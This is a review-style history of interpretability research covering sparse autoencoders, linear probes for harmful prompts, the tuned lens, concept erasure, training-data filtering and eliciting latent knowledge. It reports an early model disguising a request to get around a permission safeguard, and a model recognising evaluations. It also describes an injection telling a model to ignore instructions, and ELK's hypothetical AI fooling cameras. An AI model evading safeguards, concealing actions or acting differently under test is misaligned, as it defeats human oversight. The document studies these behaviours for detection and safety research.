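The researchers had thousands of features to interpret, so they used a scoring method that OpenAI had developed. GPT-4 read five passages in which a feature was especially active and described what the feature seemed to respond to. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the feature's activation at each token of ten other passages, half chosen at random and half chosen because the feature was strongly active in them. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

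The first five features in one dictionary give an idea of the range.

| GPT-4's description | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and to a lesser degree personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

These scores are far from perfect, and the description that scored highest is polysemantic. But the paper's claim was comparative, and in samples of 150, the features scored well above single dimensions of the residual stream, random directions and directions from two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that late features may be easier to understand from their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.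 One of their clearest examples supports this: removing a feature that responded to apostrophes mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token.

They also tested the features on indirect object identification, the task for which Redwood had traced a circuit in GPT-2 small. They ran Pythia-410M on a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" and on a copy with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob". Then they changed the activation $x$ on the first sentence by giving some of its features the strengths they had on the second:

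$$x' = x + \sum_{j \in F} (\bar c_j - c_j)\, f_j$$

Here $F$ is the set of features they changed, and $\bar c_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the sentence about Vanessa. They picked the features with the circuit-finding program ACDC and measured how close the model's predictions came to those it made for the other sentence.

Changing a few sparse features brought the predictions as close to the target as changing a larger number of directions from principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main directions in data. This advantage came from the sparsity penalty, since a dictionary trained without it did no better than principal component analysis. The experiment addressed a narrower question than Redwood's because it located the information about the name at one layer but did not explain how the model chose between the names.

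The autoencoders also lost a lot of information. When the researchers replaced one layer's activations in Pythia-70M with their reconstructions, the model's perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss) rose from 25 to 40, an increase of 0.47 in the loss. The method worked poorly on MLPs, where many features never became active. As the researchers varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no sudden change to indicate a natural choice for the number of features. They took this as some evidence that an activation may not have a single correct decomposition.

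### Anthropic and the larger models

Anthropic was working on the same method in parallel and published its results within weeks. It studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, much smaller than either Pythia model, but trained its autoencoders on 8 billion activations, compared with at most 50 million for Pythia. Its largest dictionary had 131,000 features. Anthropic credited the interim reports and the Pythia paper as independent investigations, and both groups were responding to *Toy Models of Superposition*. Conjecture helped start this line of research, but judging by Sharkey's estimate of a few months at most, it would probably have begun anyway.

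Nobody yet knew whether sparse autoencoders would work on large models. In 2024 Anthropic trained three on Claude 3 Sonnet, its medium-sized production model, and found interpretable features there too. Leo Gao, one of EleutherAI's founders, led OpenAI's work applying the method to GPT-4. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that year that scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models was one of its two main goals. Cost had not prevented the method from going from artificial data to frontier models in about eighteen months.

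Sharkey expected sparse autoencoders to remain central to interpretability for some time, but he listed problems that making them larger would not solve by itself. Sparse autoencoders find directions that are easy to separate, which may not be the ones the network uses. Their features are probably too fine-grained. They also do not explain how features interact, so researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere later built circuits out of the features.

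### Simple probes do better

By 2025 Google DeepMind's team had changed its mind. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, they should help with some practical task that people could describe without mentioning interpretability. They chose the task of detecting prompts in which a user asks for something harmful, and used the instruction-tuned, 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

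The team compared a classifier that used the autoencoder's features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations. They trained both on 4,046 labelled prompts, some containing jailbreaks. The harder test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks absent from the training set. The team also included harmless requests involving harmful text, such as a request to put it in capital letters. They expected the autoencoder's features to do well on this test, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training prompts.

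| Classifier | Prompts like those in training | New prompts and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One autoencoder feature | Could not fit even the training prompts | Much worse |
| About 20 autoencoder features | Good | Distinctly worse |

Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had apparently discarded some of the information about harmful intent.

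The autoencoder did help in one way, because its features revealed that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, for example in how often they ended with a bracket. The team removed these differences before the comparison. Removing them favoured the linear probes, which might otherwise have learned to detect brackets.

This experiment was only one of the reasons Smith and colleagues changed course. Other groups had reported disappointing results when using sparse autoencoders to make models forget information or to steer their behaviour, and the successes seemed to involve rather contrived tasks. The team gave sparse autoencoder research a lower priority, speculated that the field had invested too much in it, and recommended linear probes as a way to monitor frontier models with little compute.

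Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, and found that simple methods could match the autoencoders even at finding accidental patterns and mistakes in datasets. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that promising results had repeatedly misled them, and that the improvement disappeared when they tried harder to find a strong alternative.

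A linear probe needs labelled examples of what it is meant to detect, so someone must already know what to look for, whereas an autoencoder needs no labels and can reveal something nobody thought to test for. The negative results from these comparisons are strong evidence against using autoencoders to detect a known property, but weaker evidence against using them to explore. Smith and colleagues still thought autoencoders were promising for investigating mysterious failures.

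### Different runs find different features

Conjecture tested whether a dictionary was correct by checking whether it agreed with another dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran a cleaner version of this test at EleutherAI in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders, each with about 33,000 features, on the same layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the features of the two autoencoders one-to-one to make the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions).

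The two runs shared only 42% of their features. Runs on the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3, with 131,000 features, shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some made sense, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features.

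Agreement between runs also depends on the autoencoder's design. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer type that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. The older type, with the sparsity penalty that Conjecture used, was more consistent, and earlier researchers had found more than 90% agreement with smaller dictionaries of that type on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement, but larger dictionaries reduced it, which weakens the hope that scaling up would reveal the true list of features.

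Cunningham and colleagues had hoped that listing every feature in a model would make it possible to guarantee that the model would never do something dangerous, such as deceive people. If each run produces a different list, no single list can support that guarantee. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an autoencoder provides one useful way to divide up a model's activations, which may not be the way the model itself divides them.

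Individual features can also have unexpected gaps. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined what happens as dictionaries grow. A feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra and geometry, which seems harmless. Absorption is more troublesome, because a feature for words that begin with L may stay inactive on "lion" if the autoencoder has a separate feature for that word. The sparsity penalty encourages this, since activating one feature that covers both facts incurs a smaller penalty than activating two. Someone who monitored the general feature would not know about the exceptions.

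Two further results cast doubt on the evidence that had made the method attractive. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that features from transformers with random weights were about as interpretable as features from trained ones. An interpretability score like the one in the Pythia paper therefore cannot establish that a feature reflects anything the model has learned, because the feature may reflect patterns in the text itself. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data. Conjecture had recovered nearly all of the features in its own artificial data, so success on one such dataset does not reliably predict success on another.

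### Audits before release

Anthropic now examines a model's features before releasing it. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found features that were active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail, and that seemed to represent the situation as artificial and test-like. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, suppressing these features made the model much less likely to remark that it was being tested, and in some cases made it misbehave more often. Even then, it behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models.

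This is better evidence than a feature's label, because the researchers changed the features and observed the effect. It also addressed whether the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising a test, which the researchers could not learn from reading its answers.

The report that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 has a section on the model's internals. Anthropic monitored activations at scale across reinforcement learning transcripts and studied the representations behind overly aggressive actions. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of these methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to estimate which features influenced the model's behavior.

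The audit used these features to interpret several incidents with early versions of the model. In one, a safeguard stopped the model from starting a process with elevated permissions. The model agreed that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising the request. According to the *Claude Mythos Preview system card*, features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these incidents. Anthropic concluded that the early versions were aware they were being deceptive, even where their written reasoning left this unclear.

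That conclusion depends heavily on the labels. A feature labelled "concealment" because it is active in stories about hiding things might also become active when a model merely considers hiding something, or notices that its action could look suspicious. Absorption and the differences between runs are further reasons for caution, particularly about treating an inactive feature as reassurance. The case for using the features as leads for investigators to check in other ways is much stronger, and Google DeepMind's team still endorsed a similar use. Anthropic examined the internals of its later model Claude Opus 4.7 in a similar way.

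### Conjecture after 2022

Conjecture helped to start this research but did not lead it for long. It had already announced in its retrospective that it was moving its product work into a separate brand, Lemma Labs, and had become more interested in coordination, meaning efforts to get laboratories and researchers to put safety ahead of new capabilities. At its founding, Conjecture had doubted that this was feasible, but other alignment groups had proved more willing to cooperate than it expected.

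Leahy himself went furthest in that direction. He took part in the first AI Safety Summit in 2023 and testified about AI before Canada's House of Commons. According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, he led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence.

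## EleutherAI's open models and the tuned lens

Much of the research described so far depended on models that EleutherAI trained. Redwood's story generator was a version of GPT-Neo, and other researchers traced circuits and trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia. EleutherAI released its models partly to make such work possible, but it had to defend that decision because people who only wanted to build more capable AI could download the models too.

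### From the Pile to GPT-NeoX-20B

OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training data and gave few details about it, so EleutherAI's volunteers collected their own, according to the group's history of its first year. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) described the dataset in *The Pile*, published on New Year's Day. The dataset holds 825 GiB (nearly 900 gigabytes) of text, about 97% of it English, from 22 sources that include web pages, research papers, court opinions, computer code and film subtitles.

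To test the mixture, Gao and colleagues trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters on equal-sized samples of the Pile, filtered web text and raw web text. The Pile model predicted research papers and code much better than the other two. It guessed the last word of a passage about as accurately as the filtered-web model (50.1% against 49.7%). Some of the sources were legally doubtful. Books3, which made up 12% of the training mixture, came from a file-sharing site that, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged, had no authorisation from the books' owners.

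EleutherAI then trained its models on the Pile, starting with GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021. GPT-NeoX-20B took a year, partly because of a chip shortage. EleutherAI (2022) set its full release for 9 February 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) reported in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they trained it on 96 graphics processors. It could run on two high-end gaming cards, though fine-tuning took much more hardware. As far as they knew, it was the largest model of its type that anyone could download, though it was only about a ninth the size of the largest GPT-3.

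Researchers had earlier found that giving GPT-3 a few worked examples did not improve its answers on a broad test of academic knowledge. Black and colleagues found that five examples did help GPT-NeoX-20B and FairSeq, another family of open models. They took this as a warning against judging an evaluation method by its results on one model.

### The argument over release

One of EleutherAI's three reasons for building and releasing a model like GPT-3 was that some safety research, especially interpretability, requires the weights of a large model, because certain abilities appear only at larger sizes. GPT-3 already existed and had caused no catastrophe, so the volunteers were confident that models of its size were safe enough to study. But they would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might be able to do.

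EleutherAI also argued that OpenAI had done more than 99% of the damage by publishing its paper on GPT-3, which showed that anyone with enough money could scale up a known design. If volunteers could build such a model with donated computing time, well-funded organisations certainly could, and several already had. Finally, EleutherAI argued that withholding models would not protect the public from machine-written disinformation. It called language models a "Photoshop for text" and thought society needed to study the attacks and develop defences.

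Black and colleagues added that opponents of release did not propose to stop using large models themselves. Black's group accepted that releasing GPT-NeoX-20B might speed up work on capabilities, as Gao and colleagues had for the Pile, but both groups thought the risk worth taking.

Hobbhahn and Räuker, who surveyed views on whether safety researchers should risk accelerating AI, were less sure. An EleutherAI member replied to their post that EleutherAI's models were too far behind the frontier to contribute much to capabilities, and that alignment research might need large language models to have any chance of generalising. Hobbhahn and Räuker agreed that open models helped safety research, but answered that researchers who did not care about safety could benefit from access too. They wanted to discuss how far the argument for open models applied, and when a model should stay closed even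 if opening it would help alignment research.

EleutherAI's arguments partly weaken each other. If other groups would soon have released similar models anyway, its own releases did little harm, but they also did less good than it hoped. The good is easier to document than any acceleration, since dozens of the experiments in this field ran on GPT-Neo, GPT-J or Pythia. Any acceleration also may not have come from the weights, because EleutherAI published its training code too, which any developer could use. InfoQ (2021) reported that the software behind GPT-J had made training 125% more efficient than it had been for GPT-Neo.

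### Pythia

The effect of size was hard to isolate in the early models because GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B also differed in their code, tokenizers and amount of training text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) tried to remove these differences by training models of eight sizes, with 70M, 160M, 410M, 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B parameters. They trained two versions of each size, one on the Pile and one on a copy without near-duplicate documents.

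The team trained all eight models in each Pythia set on the same text in the same order. Each training step used 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion tokens over 143,000 steps. The team saved snapshots of each model before training, after steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then after every thousandth step. It also released a program that reconstructs exactly which passages were used at each step. For consistency, the team accepted some settings that it expected to hurt the smaller models, but the Pythia models still performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same sizes.

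This record made it possible to ask whether a model memorises text more readily if the text comes late in training. Biderman and colleagues expected that it would, because later layers of learning would have less time to absorb and rework the text. For each passage in the training data, they gave the 12-billion-parameter model the first 32 tokens and checked whether it reproduced the next 32 exactly. If position makes no difference, the number $k$ of memorised passages in a batch should follow a Poisson distribution with the same average $\lambda$ from the start of training to the end:

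$$P(k) = \frac{\lambda^k e^{-\lambda}}{k!}$$

The counts fitted this distribution extremely well, so a developer can't keep a model from memorising sensitive passages by putting them at the beginning of training. Biderman and colleagues still recommended putting them there, to give the developer a chance to notice the problem before training ends.

They also retrained models of four sizes on the last 21 billion tokens of training data, 7% of the total, starting from a saved snapshot and replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. All four gave fewer stereotyped answers than the originals on WinoBias, which tests whether a model links occupations with stereotyped pronouns. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. The retrained models predicted text in general almost as well as the originals. The replaced pronouns must have caused the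 change in WinoBias results, since nothing else in the training differed, but a general preference for "she" could account for some of it. Results on a second test of bias were noisier.

Another experiment shows how small models can mislead researchers. About 45% of the way through training, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on arithmetic and trivia questions whose terms appeared more often in the training data. The smaller models, many of which could barely do the tasks, largely lacked this pattern. A researcher who had only the smaller models would have concluded that term frequency hardly mattered.

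### The logit lens

A transformer's last step turns the finished residual stream into logits. In 2020 a researcher who writes under the name nostalgebraist tried applying that step early, in *interpreting GPT*. With $h_\ell$ as the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $W_U$ as the output matrix, the logit lens is

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\, W_U$$

LayerNorm is the usual rescaling step. The formula treats all later layers as if they added nothing. On the sentence about Mary and John, the lens might rank "the" first in the early layers and "Mary" only after the name movers have run. In GPT-2 the readings moved fairly steadily towards the final answer, as if each layer were refining a guess.

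The logit lens worked much worse on other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that on one passage it gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, its top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the last input token.

It was also biased towards some words and against others. To measure this, Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's predictions over many texts, did the same for the model's final predictions, and compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

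$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every entry $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the two distributions match. The bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By comparison, the average predictions of the 160-million and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differ by 0.0068 bits. Such a large bias makes it hard to treat the lens's readings as a guess that improves with evidence. Anyone who knew which words the lens underrated at layer 10 could predict how the guess would change by the final layer, whatever the text.

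### Training a lens for each layer

The logit lens is inaccurate partly because it ignores what later layers add. Suppose, leaving out the rescaling, that the residual stream is just two numbers, the logits for "Mary" and "John". At some middle layer they are 1 and 2, so the logit lens gives "John". But if the remaining layers add 3 to the "Mary" logit on almost every input, the final answer will be "Mary", by 4 to 2. Adding a constant of (3, 0) to the stream before reading it would correct the error. A middle layer may also store information along different directions from the ones the output matrix reads, and correcting for that requires multiplying the stream by a matrix.

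The tuned lens adds both corrections, with a separate matrix $A_\ell$ and constant $b_\ell$ for each layer:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The model itself stays fixed. Training adjusts only $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, to bring the reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction $p$:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big) \right]$$

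Belrose and colleagues trained each lens to match the model's own prediction because a lens trained on the true next word might learn to predict things the model had not computed. Training took 250 steps, and lenses for every layer of a model took less than an hour on eight GPUs.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tested models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT, BLOOM and Pythia families, and GPT-NeoX-20B. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens on all of them, including at every layer of Pythia and GPT-NeoX-20B, and much less bias. Lenses also still worked after a model was fine-tuned. One trained on Meta's LLaMA 13B worked about as well on conversations with Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, as one trained on Vicuna itself.

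A trained lens could still base its readings on information that the model ignores. To check, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions in the residual stream that mattered most to the lens. They mean-ablated one direction $v$ at a time, which turns the activation $h$ into $r(h, v)$, and measured how much the reading changed:

$$\sigma(v) = \mathbb{E}\left[ D_{KL}\big(\mathrm{TunedLens}(h) \,\|\, \mathrm{TunedLens}(r(h, v))\big) \right]$$

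Then they ablated the same directions while the model was running and measured the change in its final output. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the two rankings of directions had a correlation of 0.89. No direction had a large effect on the lens's output and little effect on the model's, but even directions with almost no effect on the lens's output had some effect on the model's. The lens therefore relied on directions the model also used, but missed some of them.

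### Reading the middle layers

Researchers at Berkeley had used the logit lens to study prompts that contain wrong examples, and found that a model's middle layers were often more accurate than its last layer. They could not check this on BLOOM or GPT-Neo, where the logit lens worked badly. With the tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues found the same pattern in three of these models, with accuracy peaking at an early layer and falling to chance by the last. To pursue the idea that a model's internals can be more accurate than its answers, EleutherAI later trained "quirky" models to make systematic errors.

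Belrose and colleagues also used the lens to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. They gave Pythia 12B nine sets of questions, with and without an added message telling it to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the probability the lens gave each answer at every layer. They then trained a standard outlier detector on normal prompts only and tested whether it could identify the attacked ones. For comparison, they tested a simpler method that measured how far the activations in the middle layer were from their usual values.

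| Questions | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Distance in middle layer | Model's accuracy, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 67.1% → 0.0% |
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 82.9% → 49.1% |
| Easy school science (ARC-Easy) | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 72.8% → 31.7% |
| Hard school science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 43.5% → 24.7% |
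| Science exams (SciQ) | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 95.5% → 62.6% |

The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random attacked prompt as more unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tuned lens usually beat the logit lens, but it clearly beat the distance method on only one of the nine sets. On questions about the timing of events, the distance method scored 1 and the tuned lens scored 0.74 at best. As with sparse autoencoders, a simpler method did about as well on the practical task. The experiment used only one form of attack and compared it only with unaltered prompts, so the detectors may have been reacting to any unexpected sentence, including a harmless one.

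Belrose and colleagues used Pythia's training snapshots to test whether questions that take a model more layers to answer also take longer to learn. For each question, they counted how many layers the finished 12-billion-parameter model needed before its top answer stopped changing, then found when in training its answer had settled. The two measures were positively correlated in all 11 sets of questions they reported, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66. The tuned lens gave a stronger correlation than the logit lens in eight of the sets.

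### Erasing a concept

EleutherAI researchers also developed a method for removing a concept from a model's activations, *LEACE* (2023). Let $x$ be an activation, and let $z$ be 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is English. The method changes $x$ as little as possible, in average squared distance, while making its covariance with $z$ zero. If researchers know the label of every text, the edit is

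$$x' = x - \Sigma_{xz}\Sigma_{zz}^{+}\,(z - \mathbb{E}[z])$$

where $\Sigma_{xz}$ is the covariance of $x$ and $z$, and $\Sigma_{zz}^{+}$ is the (pseudo)inverse of the variance of $z$. This shifts the French and English activations so that both groups have the same average. Another version needs labels only for fitting and then works on unlabelled text. Afterwards, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss at predicting the language, on standard measures such as log loss, than one that ignores the activation. The guarantee does not cover other classifiers. If every English text ended up at 0 and the French ones were split evenly between −1 and 1, the averages would match, but squaring the number would reveal the language perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines a further gap, in which a concept erased from a dataset as a whole stays readable within part of it. Gender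 might be unreadable across all biographies, for example, but readable among the nurses. The method is still in use despite these limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* adopts it as its main eraser, and *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) analyses it as a standard case.

### What stayed in use

The logit lens remains in use despite its known faults. *Week 1*, the opening unit of Northeastern University's course on interpretability, teaches it as a core technique. The logit lens needs no training, so a student can try it on a new open model within minutes, whereas the tuned lens requires a set of trained maps for each model.

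The compute required would not prevent anyone from training a tuned lens for a much larger model. The maps for all 36 layers of the largest Pythia contain about 944 million numbers, or 8% of the model's parameters. A standard transformer layer has about twelve times as many parameters as its map, so this share should stay about the same as models grow. But the largest model in the original tests had 20 billion parameters. Large companies have mostly adopted related techniques, such as Google DeepMind's use of the output matrix on Chinchilla and the probe in Anthropic's production filter. Reading a model's intermediate activations has therefore held up at frontier scale, but there is less evidence for the tuned lens itself.

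Pythia was still a common test subject in 2026, when Xu compared its circuits with those of OLMo, a later model family from the Allen Institute for AI that also comes with its training data and snapshots. EleutherAI returned to Pythia's design in 2025 to test what happens when a model is never trained on certain text.

### Filtering the training data

In 2021, Gao and colleagues opposed cleaning up training data to prevent harmful output, calling the approach "unproductive". They argued that a person can read a racist text without adopting its views, and that models should learn to do the same. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested data filtering as a safeguard for open models. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because Gao and colleagues were mainly concerned with attitudes, which a model can recognise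 and reject. O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep models from learning facts that could help someone make a biological weapon.

EleutherAI had defended releasing its models by arguing that they were far behind the frontier. That defence had also weakened by 2025, when, according to O'Brien and colleagues, open models tended to be only six to twelve months behind closed ones. A developer can't withdraw released weights or monitor their use, and existing safeguards typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

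The filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for terms from a list that a language model had compiled from biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91% of the total, went straight into the training data. A small classifier then checked the rest and removed those it labeled dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In a stricter version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search flagged.

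The team then trained models with the same architecture as Pythia 6.9B on filtered and unfiltered data, for 550 billion tokens each. To measure dangerous knowledge, it used a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. Always choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. It also ran a harder version in which the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others.

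On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not measurably suffer. The team then tried to teach them the missing material by fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant papers. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles.

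Filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, and they answered questions about a paper well when given its abstract. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complemented each other, but no combination withstood attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text. Adding false information about biology to the training data brought no clear benefit and often raised the models' scores.

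The fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, so a determined group could run a much longer one. The questions also test factual knowledge, which is only part of what making a weapon would require. The most important limitation is that the models had only 6.9 billion parameters. A frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology that remains in its training data, and this experiment can't rule that out.

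O'Brien and colleagues cite public statements from frontier developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, that they had worked on removing harmful content from their training data. As of August 2025, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the result. These companies had started at about the same time as EleutherAI, so its experiment does not explain their decision to filter. The experiment gave outsiders a measured example of filtering, with public data, filters and models. It also suggested that owners of closed models could train them without the dangerous material, then supply that material in the prompt for users they trust.

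## Probes for what a model knows

With the tuned lens, EleutherAI found that a model's middle layers sometimes contain a more accurate answer than the one the model outputs. ARC's research already centred on the gap between what a model knows and what it reports. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that people cannot check for themselves. Here, a model "knows" a fact if its internal computation depends on it, for instance to make a correct prediction.

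### The diamond in the vault

In ARC's example, an AI system protects a diamond in a high-security building called the SmartVault. The owner watches through a camera but cannot follow everything the system does. Part of the system, a network called the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system carries out the actions that score best.

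Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predicted footage would still show a diamond, so people would approve the actions. But the predictor must have taken the tampering into account to predict that footage correctly, and ARC wanted to recover that information. More cameras might help for a while, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that made them all show a diamond.

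An obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, which ARC called the reporter, and train it to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers only for scenes they understand, so they would have to hope the reporter also answers correctly in scenes they don't. But a reporter that converts the predictor's own information into an answer (a direct translator) would do as well in training as one that works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions (a human simulator).

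| Scene | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond visibly stolen | No | No | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera undetectably fooled | No | Yes | No |

Training looks for the reporter $r$ with the lowest average loss:

$$L(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(r(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

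Here $s_i$ is the predictor's internal state for scene $i$, $a_i$ is the person's answer, and $\ell$ penalises a mismatch. If people label every scene correctly, both reporters match every $a_i$ and have the same loss, however many scenes are in the training set. Human mistakes favour the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 scenes, the human simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and incurs no penalty, while the direct translator is penalised for its 20 true answers.

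The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to favour the direct translator. One idea was to reward reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the predictor's internal state. *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample in which a reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would vary with the state without being true.

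ARC's usual approach was to reject a training method if anyone could describe a plausible case in which it failed, even an unlikely one. In December 2021 it hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards a solution or towards a clear account of why the problem is hard. EleutherAI and Redwood asked the easier question of whether methods trained on easy cases give correct answers on harder ones in actual language models.

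### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI used linear probes as its reporters. Each probe computes a score, $w \cdot h + b$, from the activations $h$ of one layer. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ so that true statements score higher than false ones.

To test such probes, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to do this. The models learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name Bob appeared. In the addition questions, for example, a model that saw "Bob" accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so it would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false. The researchers wrote 12 sets of questions and fine-tuned eight open models on each, producing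 96 quirky models. The open models were six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B.

They trained probes on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". Their score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one (0.5 is chance). In the most demanding test, they trained on the easiest quarter of the questions and tested on the hardest quarter, because in practice people could check only the easy answers. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful answers the probe recovered:

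$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The ceiling was an average AUROC of 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The floor was 0.53, from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. The best method gave the probe the model's activations on both possible answers to each question. It scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between floor and ceiling, and recovered 89% without the step from easy to hard questions.

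Results varied widely between subjects, which the average doesn't show. The best method recovered 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but only 40% on science questions. Larger and more capable models generally gave better results.

The choice of layer also mattered. Probes on middle layers usually tracked the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe had at least 95% of the best layer's advantage over chance. This rule required no labelled examples of the model being wrong.

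They also tested two methods that find a direction without labels, by looking for consistency between a statement and its negation. Because these methods need no labels, they can train directly on questions people cannot answer. But one of them, contrast-consistent search, recovered 54% of the gap when it trained on easy questions and only 15% when it trained on all questions. With more varied prompt wording on Mistral 7B, its score after training on easy questions fell from 67% to about zero, while the best supervised method fell only from 87% to 83%.

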